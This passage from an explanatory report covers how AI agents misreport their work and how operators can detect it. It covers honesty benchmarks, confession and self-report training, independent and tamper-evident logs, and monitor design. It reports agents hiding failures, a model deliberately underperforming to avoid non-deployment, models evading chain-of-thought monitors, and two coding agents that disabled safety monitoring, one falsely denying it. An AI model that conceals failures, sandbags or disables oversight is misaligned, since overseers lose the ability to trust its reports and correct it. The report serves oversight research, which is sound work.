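One difference is that Guo and colleagues arranged for every task to fail, so their rates are shares of failures, while an operator sees a mix of failed and successful tasks. Suppose the warehouse's agent runs 1,000 tasks a month, a tool fails in 20 of them, and the agent hides 60% of those failures. That makes 12 false reports, or 1.2% of all tasks. Both percentages describe the same agent, though someone selling it would presumably quote the lower one.

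The previous section's figure of 69.3% for overstated success is a share of claims already known to be false, so it doesn't measure how often agents hide failures.

The tests also measure different behaviour. DecepEval includes agents that cheat on software tests, while Guo and colleagues looked only at whether the agent disclosed a problem. Researchers invent the faults, so the mix of easy and hard ones reflects their choices rather than how real equipment breaks. When METR assessed the companies, it gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies and relied more on real incidents and on how the models had been trained.

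The reported rates also depend on how accurate the judges are. Xu and colleagues had 20 volunteers check 100 of their judge's decisions, with five people checking each one, and the combined human verdict agreed with the judge in 97% of cases. That much disagreement matters little for a rate of 80%, but errors by the judge could account for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5%. Most of the disagreements were about information that an agent had left out without stating anything false, and the judge tended to be stricter than the volunteers. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can interpret a benchmark number until its makers have published how they labelled the cases and tested the labels for shortcuts.

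Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the tasks and the judge stay the same. The effect of a fixed answer format or an added incentive is more useful to an operator than any headline rate. Somebody could test whether agents have improved since 2025 by running current models on Guo and colleagues' 200 public tasks.

### Rewarding confessions

Developers have also tried to change what models report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives its normal answer and is then asked to write a separate confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about.

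A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward from cheating and gets another for the admission. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, alongside ordinary tasks. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that confession training made up 25% of the mix.

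A routine request of this kind can reveal what the main report omits. Anthropic describes a 2026 model that secretly changed an experiment, let the run look successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of runs. This is a share of all runs, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. That share would be roughly 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the runs, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

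OpenAI says that almost all of the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Confession training can't do much about this kind of confusion. For example, an agent that lost an instruction during context compaction will truthfully report that it followed all the instructions it can see.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name the instruction it had broken, and less likely to say that it wasn't sure. That is useful to an operator, but the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest, since a model that says it is unsure isn't clearly lying.

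On one test, the model was less likely to confess fully after training. It had been told that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the cases where it didn't confess fully, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Its account therefore left out why it acted, which is one of the three claims from the first section.

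### Training on small admissions

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) used a much simpler method, called self-report fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts, none of which involves an agent or a secret. In half of them the model gives a wrong answer, and in all of them it then says truthfully whether its answer was right.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as steering a student towards a suspicious link during a lesson, and instructed it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards they asked it whether it had hidden goals.

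The answers were graded with an F1 score, which combines the share of real hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. A perfect score is 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model scored 0.98 and almost never admitted to an objective it hadn't been given. These figures imply that it failed to admit only 3% or 4% of its real hidden objectives.

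Getting the details of a hidden objective was harder. Each objective had three parts, and repeated questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. When the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story, questioning still worked in three of the four tasks but failed in the other. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals, partly because some of the objectives, like booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful.

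The training made the model more willing to talk about its hidden objectives, but it still pursued them as successfully as before. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's standing instructions, the trained model followed the operator in 61% of cases, down from 72% before training. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li) also reports that the trained model makes more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training.

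The loss of obedience complicates the main result because the model had been told to keep a secret, and a model that follows instructions less closely would reveal more. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but doubt it was the main cause. They also point out that a model can easily repeat an objective written in its prompt but may be unable to describe a habit it picked up in training.

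In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to admit those errors. The benefit mostly disappeared. When they instead trained it to stand by the wrong answers it believed, much of the benefit came back. The training therefore seems to teach a model to say what it believes, which helps operators only when its beliefs about the run are correct.

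### Training agents to raise an alarm

Both of these methods depend on somebody asking. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to report while they work. They created 45 artificial settings in which an agent was told to pursue a secret side task, and collected about 400 pairs of example runs for each model. They inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each step that served the side task, then trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the results. The training is meant to make reporting a habit, so that the model calls the tool whenever it acts covertly, whatever its goals are.

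The test used 15 new settings with longer runs and measured the share of runs in which the agent both completed the harmful side task and escaped detection.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

These percentages depend on both how well the agent does the side task and how often it stays silent about it, so an agent that was bad at the task would score well even if it never reported anything. For GPT-4.1, the training seems to have barely changed the success rate, so the agent probably reported around nine in ten of its successful attacks.

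The trained agents raised almost no false alarms. A separate monitor, set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported. The habit of reporting carried over to a scenario in which the agent, without being told to misbehave, leaked confidential information to avoid being replaced.

When Lee and colleagues searched for prompts that would defeat the training, they found some that greatly reduced self-reporting. Combining self-reports with a monitor held up better than either alone. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, the conference version of the work, describes the training as a way to make misbehaviour visible without assuming that anyone can prevent it. The training also targets covert misbehaviour. A warehouse subagent that misreads a label isn't hiding anything, and no result here suggests that it would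 call the reporting tool.

### Can a model learn to admit only what its trainer can detect?

The main objection to honesty training is that it rewards whatever the judge accepts as honest, whether or not it is. Suppose a model has made a serious error that the judge would discover only 1% of the time. If the model's confession omits the error, the judge accepts it 99% of the time. If the model admits the error, the judge may misunderstand the complicated explanation and reject it, say 10% of the time. Omitting the error therefore earns the reward more often, and over many rounds the model would learn to admit minor faults and leave out the serious one.

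Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. In their example, an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the model learns the trick. In its confession, the model can then show the judge how the trick worked. If the judge accepts this more than half of the time, the honest confession is more likely to earn the reward than a second attempt to fool the judge.

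In one experiment, a model had to write letters with a set number of words in each sentence. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the letter and the model's confession of any miscounts. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. But by the end of training, the model confessed to nearly all of its miscounts, even though a false confession could have fooled the judge in the same way.

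This answers the simplest version of the objection, because the model was admitting things that the judge would often have missed. But a miscount is easy to confirm once somebody points to the sentence. The experiment doesn't cover cases like the 99% example, where the judge struggles even with the explanation in front of it. A developer could offer a larger reward for admitting something serious, which might restore the incentive to be honest. But that would also increase the incentive to invent confessions, and the previous section described how an agent's false confession can lead it to damage sound work.

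Another reply is that trainers can reward honesty about faults they already know of and hope the habit spreads. *Spilling the Beans* supports this, since training a model to admit trivial errors about school facts led it to reveal secret objectives. The effect of the alarm training also spread from ordered misbehaviour to misbehaviour that nobody had ordered. In both cases, though, the researchers could recognise the misbehaviour when they scored the test, and no test of this kind can show that a model admits things its testers can't recognise.

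The same problem affects OpenAI's 4.4% figure. The researchers could count a missed confession only if they knew that the model had done something wrong, so they recorded a violation as good behaviour if the model didn't confess it and their checks didn't catch it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

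On present evidence, the objection holds for faults that a judge can't confirm even after hearing about them. It is much weaker for faults that are hard to find but easy to check, as many of an operator's incidents are. If the warehouse agent admits that it listed a pallet as present after an empty scan, somebody can check the shelf. The manager learns much less if the agent says it has nothing to confess.

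## What makes a log independent of the system it records?

An operator who doubts an agent's report needs a record that the agent had no part in making, but few agents come with one. The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log, and often saves it where the agent can edit it. Cryptography can reveal whether anyone changed a log after it was saved, but it can't recover an event that was never logged.

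### Four tests

A log's independence depends on who writes each entry, who can alter it, who decides what to record, and who summarizes the log. If the system being recorded can do any of these things, the log can mislead the operator.

Who writes a log matters a great deal when the question is whether somebody approved an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. But a separate server issues the firm's approvals, and its log has none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, and the agent's log shows only that its chat window registered a confirmation. It also matters when a log entry is written. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM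 Agents* (2026) cites guidance that software should create an entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it when the job is finished.

An operator can check whether an agent is able to alter its own log by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a line. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. PocketOS lost its nearby backups along with its database, and a log in the agent's workspace could be lost the same way. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

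A record can be accurate and impossible to alter but still misleading if the agent chooses what goes into it. The agent might be able to switch off logging, send a request through a route that isn't logged, or discard a scan as a misreading.

The summary of the log is the easiest part to overlook. If the agent searches the log and reports "no unusual requests", the manager is still relying on the agent's own account, however good the log is. For the check to be independent, a person or a separate program has to search the log.

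### Five records of one action

Suppose that at 01:40 the warehouse agent releases pallet 3051 to a haulier. It sends a loading instruction to the haulier's computer through a gateway, a program that all the agent's outgoing requests must pass through. A forklift driver then takes the pallet over a weighing plate in the floor at door 3. These steps leave five records.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Who decides what to record | Who summarises it |
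|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | The agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Log in the agent's workspace | The scaffolding | The agent, if it can write to the folder | Whoever wrote the scaffolding | Usually the agent |
| Gateway log | The gateway | The staff who run the gateway | The operator, by choosing which requests must use it | Whoever searches it |
| Haulier's log | The haulier's computer | The haulier | The haulier | The haulier |
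| Weighing plate's log | The plate | Anyone with access to its memory | The installer, by choosing its position and settings | Whoever reads it |

The gateway log passes all four tests if the agent has no login to the gateway and no other route out. The plate passes if the manager reads the plate's memory directly. If she gets the readings only through the agent, which corrects entries that look wrong, the plate is no more independent than the stock list.

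The most independent record isn't always the most informative. The plate might show that 412 kg crossed at 01:43, but not which pallet it was. The gateway log identifies the pallet, but only by the number the agent put in its instruction. The log proves that the agent sent that number, but not that the number was right. If it was wrong, the gateway and the haulier would both accurately record the wrong number, because both copied it from the same message. Their agreement therefore wouldn't show that the number was right. The haulier's log is separate evidence only where the haulier adds something of its own, such as a scan when the lorry arrives.

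Other parties also have interests. The haulier may prefer not to find a pallet it has lost. The warehouse company runs the gateway, so a client seeking compensation might trust the gateway's log less than the manager does.

### The transcript and its only writer

Investigators rely heavily on transcripts, and a transcript usually has only one writer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks, the ready-made software that people use to build and run agents. In all sixteen, only the scaffolding wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the scaffolding. The other three kept a log that software can add to but not edit, though the scaffolding wrote that too. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found no framework with a record that an outsider could check.

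Scaffolding can accidentally lose information. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. In one run, the model sent three in one reply. The scaffolding rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had rejected replies without any record in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, though every transcript looked complete. Across 365 unaltered transcripts from five agents, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

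They detected these gaps by keeping a ledger, a second record outside the scaffolding. All scaffolding has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded what happened at those two points. A program then compared the ledger with the transcript, treating events found only in the ledger as omissions from the transcript and events found only in the transcript as made up. In the runs with GPT-5.5, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean transcripts.

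Readers who had only the transcript did much worse. In another set of runs, one model recognised 49% of the altered transcripts and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85%, but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Dai and colleagues designed the alterations to be hard to spot, so readers might do better with clumsier ones. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect careful reading to replace a second record.

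How independent a transcript is depends on what it is used to check. The scaffolding writes the transcript, so it is a poor check on the scaffolding but a good check on the model's summary, provided the model can't edit it. An operator who wants to know what the whole system did needs a record that the scaffolding didn't write, and the company that serves the model may have one. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's stored copy of every call matched the ledger exactly.

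### What to keep

An independent log is of little use if it leaves out what an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of information.

| Kind of information | What to keep | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs of each component | Prompts, web pages and other material the model received; its chain of thought, replies and actions; inputs and outputs of the scaffolding and filters; times and identifiers | What the model had in front of it and what it did |
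| System documentation | Exact versions of the model and system; settings such as random seeds; changes to training data, methods and scaffolding | Whether a recent change caused the fault, and how to re-run the system |
| Tool information | Each tool's version and instructions; how the agent got access; calls, results and errors; the tool's state before, during and after use | Whether a tool failed or misled the agent |

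Even a developer may struggle to explain a fault without a record of changes. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and could say only that together they may have contributed to the problem.

Activity logs can also omit the state of a tool. For example, a log of what an agent saw in a browser may not show whether somebody accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. In the warehouse, a log of requests to move a pallet wouldn't show whether the forklift's scanner was already faulty.

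The information a log needs is often scattered across several sources. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that an agent's instructions during tests may come from the task, the scaffolding and the model's provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns whoever runs the layer that coordinates multiple agents the job of keeping those agents' records consistent.

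Each agent also needs its own user account. In Zhao's case, the email gateway's log shows a message sent from the agent's account, but the agent's log doesn't contain that message. People can use the same account, so the gateway's log can't establish whether the agent or a person sent it.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain the chain of thought, and the *Singapore Consensus* also includes it. But Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their logging system. They argue that it varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Their system records the action the model proposed, the checks and approvals it went through, what ran and what changed.

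That would usually be enough to establish what happened, but an operator who also wants to know why it happened would lose some of the best evidence. A reasonable compromise is to store the chain of thought separately, where the contract allows it, and let fewer people read it.

### Privacy and retention

The main objection to keeping a complete log is privacy. It may contain personal data, the agent's reasoning and details of its access rights, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this makes the log a valuable target. The warehouse's badge records show when each worker arrived and left, and an employer could easily misuse them.

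Ezell and colleagues reply that incident reports can contain redacted logs, with fuller versions available only to investigators, and that developers can replace users' names with anonymous identifiers. Zhao adds that a second record needs only the details that would settle the question. If the question is which files an agent emailed, for instance, the gateway can store a code computed from each attachment instead of the attachment itself.

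Encryption can limit access further. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. This works while the operator cooperates, but the keys for each batch of entries come from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

Storage costs and privacy policies also lead companies to delete logs early. As of 2025, Anthropic's 30-day default, described in the first section, had an exception that let it keep data for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers can extend when something needs investigation. They suggest a longer default for riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. For customers whose data the developer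 never stores, they propose strict eligibility rules. These rules may reduce misuse, but investigators would still have no developer logs for those customers.

An operator should also consider how long a loss can go unnoticed. If the warehouse counts its stock every three months, a pallet may have been missing for almost that long before anyone notices, so thirty days of logs would be too short.

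Companies may also fear creating evidence that somebody could use against them. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that legal uncertainty discourages thorough record-keeping. But a company without logs can't show that it wasn't at fault. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to support automatic logging.

### Hash chains

A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code.

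In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from the previous code and the new entry:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

Here m_i is entry number i, h_i is its code and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h_0. Each code therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

The next table shows a chain of three entries. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones. Somebody later changes entry 2 from "door 3" to "bay 14".

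| Entry | Original text | Stored code | Code recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:38, pallet 3050 at door 3 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 01:43, pallet 3051 at door 3 | b940 | 25fa |
| 3 | 01:51, pallet 3052 at door 3 | e6d3 | 083b |

Anyone who recomputes the codes will find that entry 2 gives 25fa, not the b940 stored in the log. The forger can replace the stored code with 25fa, but then entry 3 no longer matches, because its stored code depends on b940. If the forger replaces that code too, the chain is consistent again and nobody can detect the change from the log alone. But a client who wrote down the last code, e6d3, on the night will notice that it is now 083b.

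Removing the last entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain. Somebody can notice the removal only if they know there were three entries or have a copy of the last code.

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to seal the chain code of each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one:

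A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

An intruder finds only the current key and can't work backwards from it to the earlier ones, so entries from before the takeover are safe from forgery. The intruder can still delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that nothing protects log entries made after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. Cryptography also can't prevent entries from being deleted; that requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. A machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one can send each entry there as it is created, which is probably the best solution for many operators.

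The design also assumes that the machine is honest until somebody takes it over. An AI agent that writes its own log might omit events as soon as it starts logging, so there may be no trustworthy early entries to protect.

### Merkle trees

Checking a long hash chain is slow. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposed a faster structure based on the Merkle tree. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but the paper's prototype needed only 3 KB.

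To build a Merkle tree, software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one is left. That code, the root, depends on every entry.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is in the log, the log's owner supplies three codes: c, which is the hash of d2; g, which covers d0 and d1; and l, which covers d4 to d6. The checker then takes four steps:

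1. Hash d3 to get d.
2. Hash c and d together to get h.
3. Hash g and h together to get k.
4. Hash k and l together to get the root.

If the result matches a root that the checker already trusts, d3 is in the log. The checker doesn't need to see the other entries.

Each new level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is among a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

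A similar proof shows that the owner has only added to the log. When the example log had four entries, its root was k. Once it has seven, the owner supplies l, and the checker hashes k and l together. If this gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. A client of the warehouse could use this proof each morning to check that nobody had rewritten the previous day's log, without seeing other clients' data.

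### Codes in someone else's hands

Hash chains and Merkle trees both depend on somebody outside holding a code that the log's owner can't take back. Crosby and Wallach have the clients who submit events pass each new code to auditors immediately. They stress that somebody must audit the log, because an owner who knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

A dishonest owner could also show different versions of the log to different people. Each version would pass its own checks, so the people who received the codes would have to compare them to expose the difference. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

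Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient to hold the codes for a company's internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor can use a public log or a timestamping service. If they haven't agreed on one, a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, becomes worthwhile. In the researchers' tests, recording one code for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

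More simply, the warehouse could email the latest root to its thirty client firms every night. A forger could then escape detection only if all thirty firms lost the email. But anyone who controls the log can rewrite the night's entries until that email goes out. More frequent emails would shorten this period.

### Entries that are false or missing

A valid hash chain doesn't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding one to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making its scaffolding write false records. The scaffolding left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. According to Zhao, a log kept outside the scaffolding flagged all 28.

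A valid chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed and chained log contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log contains four. The agent's log passes verification whether the agent sent the extra email by another route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

Zhao gives a general argument that a log alone can't establish that every email an agent sent had approval. Zhao compares two versions of the same month. In one, the agent sends three emails, all with approval. In the other, it sends the same three and a fourth without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same result for both months. Signatures and lodged codes don't help, because they are identical too.

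A claim about an agent is easier to refute than to support. A single unapproved email refutes the claim that a person approves every email the agent sends. To support the claim, a firm needs a record that would include any unapproved email, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system. Certificate Transparency's designers, by contrast, intend browsers eventually to refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. An operator can do something similar by blocking any action that has no entry. The warehouse could keep a dock door locked until a pallet's scan has reached a log outside the agent's control. This would ensure a record of pallets that leave by that door, but not of pallets that a forklift crushes indoors.

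It also matters who or what submits the entries. Crosby and Wallach's design relies on a person or program to enter each event correctly, and protects the event only after that. In the warehouse, the gateway or the scanner should submit the entries rather than the agent.

### Sequence numbers and "still running" signals

If the scanner at door 3 numbers its scans and the agent's list goes from 5,186 to 5,188, a scan is missing from the list. The scanner has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbers its own entries can leave out an event and give its number to the next one, leaving no gap.

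Deleting old entries for privacy reasons also creates gaps, which look like tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do that avoids this problem. When the retention period ends, the system erases an entry's contents but keeps its number, its codes and the decision it recorded, so the chain still verifies and the sequence has no gap. If a number is missing, the system's checker reports it separately from an altered entry or a broken link to the previous entry.

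Sequence numbers can't show whether entries are missing from the end. If the last scan on the list is 5,260, there may have been nothing more to scan, the scanner may have failed at 03:00, or somebody may have removed the later entries. The manager can distinguish between these if the scanner sends a "still running" signal every minute, even when nothing has happened, with the time and the number of its latest scan. If the signals continue until 06:00 and the last one gives 5,260, no scans are missing from the end. If the last one gives 5,263, three scans are missing. If the signals stop at 03:00, the manager knows not to rely on the log for the final three hours.

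The signals have to reach a receiver outside the agent's control, and somebody has to get an alert when they stop. A signal from the agent shows only that the agent is running, since it can keep sending signals while leaving events out of the log. A missing signal doesn't prove that anything was lost, because batteries and networks fail too.

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine that keeps the log registers each new log with a trusted machine and writes a closing entry when it finishes. Otherwise, an intruder could delete the whole log and claim that it had never existed, or cut off the end and present the rest as complete.

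A gap shows that an entry is missing, but not what it contained. In Zhao's case, the server that issues approvals lost an hour of its log when the firm moved its storage, and one email from that hour has no approval on record. Somebody may have approved it, so Zhao treats the email as undecided and the lost hour as a separate failure of record-keeping. The warehouse manager can treat scan 5,187 the same way, then look for other evidence. If scans 5,186 and 5,188 were at 01:38 and 01:51, she has thirteen minutes to examine, and the weighing plate's reading of 412 kg at 01:43 falls within them.

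## How should monitoring be designed to catch what a system leaves out?

Logs help only if somebody reads them, and the warehouse manager is unlikely to read hers unless something already seems wrong. A monitor checks them for her while the work goes on. To catch an omission, the monitor must receive the information the agent left out, and its alert must reach someone who can act on it.

### What a monitor reads

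The agent chooses what goes into its final report, so monitoring the report alone is inadequate. A monitor that also reads the commands and tool results can detect a failure that the report doesn't mention. The chain of thought may reveal more, such as a plan the agent hasn't carried out yet or a doubt it never shared with the user. OpenAI gives a similar reason for monitoring its models' reasoning and not only their actions or final responses.

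In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work its staff give to coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time and received everything the agent had seen and done, including the chain of thought. It caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI had not found any real case of sabotage.

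The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently. This is a fairly weak test, because employees can report only what they notice, and a monitor is most useful for catching what users don't notice.

A monitor should also read the summaries that agents write of their own work. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* describes models that added instructions to their task summaries to conceal mistakes, including by inventing missing historical data without saying so. The monitor needs the original history as well, because if a summary like this replaces it during compaction, the compacted text might include the instruction to hide a mistake but not the mistake itself.

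Reading the chain of thought may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where researchers usually told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, an innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than one from Sol.

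METR gave agents a second task to attempt alongside an ordinary one and asked another model to flag the agents that were doing both. Detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent, so an operator who upgrades the agent should test the old monitor again before relying on it.

### Before or after the action

Checking each action before it runs can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down and must be done without information about later steps. Checking afterwards can draw on more information but may come too late. The coding agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

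OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build on its models, describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent without holding up each action. The monitor can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, but the agent may have already completed the action, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

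Approving each action in advance can prevent a deletion, but it can't catch an omission from a report the agent hasn't written yet, so an operator also needs a check when the report arrives. In the warehouse, a person could approve every removal of a pallet from the stock list, and a monitor could compare the six o'clock report with the night's removals. If the agent removed three pallets as duplicates and the report mentions only two, the monitor should show the manager the third before she signs off the shift.

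### Severity and alerts

Most flags are likely to be false alarms, because serious incidents are rare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees. In about 0.25% of those tasks, it did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

At that rate, 40,000 tasks would include 100 such incidents. A monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks would raise 90 correct flags and 399 false ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the other tasks, the rate that Lee and colleagues allowed their monitor, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

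Operators grade flags by severity so that people see the worst ones first. As of March, the more severe cases in OpenAI's system went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that only the highest grade, P0, pages the company's security team immediately.

OpenAI can also send alerts about a customer's agents to a system the customer's own team runs. The first message contains only an identifier, which the team uses to look up the type of concern and the request that caused it. The alert may include no reason, for example when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to store no data. Even if OpenAI reports that it paused the request, the customer still has to check whether the agent stopped and what it had already done.

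A flag doesn't prove that an agent disobeyed its instructions. OpenAI also warns that its alerts don't provide a complete audit history, so operators still need their own logs.

### Two cases from October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI published details of two incidents in which its coding agents had weakened monitoring. In both, the agents were doing routine engineering work and took ordinary instructions as permission.

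The first incident took place on 3 October and involved an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Help Net Security, a researcher had asked it to gather employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat application, without posting anything there. While repairing a testing system, the agent decided that this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts and stopped them from reaching the security team. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. This may well have been true, but it left out the fact the researcher most needed to know, that the agent had blocked the safety alerts.

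ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the discovery of the second incident to 6 October. A GPT-6 Astra agent was adapting a user's program to match code from another project that had no monitor, and it removed the monitor from the user's program. It reported that the work was finished but did not mention the removal. The user then asked directly whether it had removed an enabled monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* quotes the agent's reply: "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it."

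The agent's account didn't match the program's code. The monitor was gone, and a test that was supposed to guarantee monitoring no longer did. Anyone who compared the code before and after the work could have found this without asking the agent. Lemkin's agent admitted the deletion when he asked about it, but Astra denied what it had done, so asking an agent directly is no substitute for checking the code.

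OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI is considering two possibilities, either that the agents were overzealous in following instructions or that they have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The first is plausible because each agent had an instruction it could stretch. But both agents also considered whether to keep the monitoring, and another agent had told Astra never to disable it. Astra's false denial doesn't settle the matter, because Astra could have been concealing what it did or mistaken about it.

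OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, which presumably give agents two versions of a task that differ only in whether a monitor is involved. If agents removed monitors much more often than other components that didn't fit, that would point to evasion, but if the rates were similar, carelessness would be the better explanation. OpenAI also plans to run the agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue, and to examine their internal activations.

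OpenAI rated neither incident P0, and no automatic system stopped either run. One possible reason is that removing a monitor causes little visible damage at the time. The harm depends on what happens while the monitor is gone. Operators should therefore grade such changes by what could then happen undetected.

### What silence can mean

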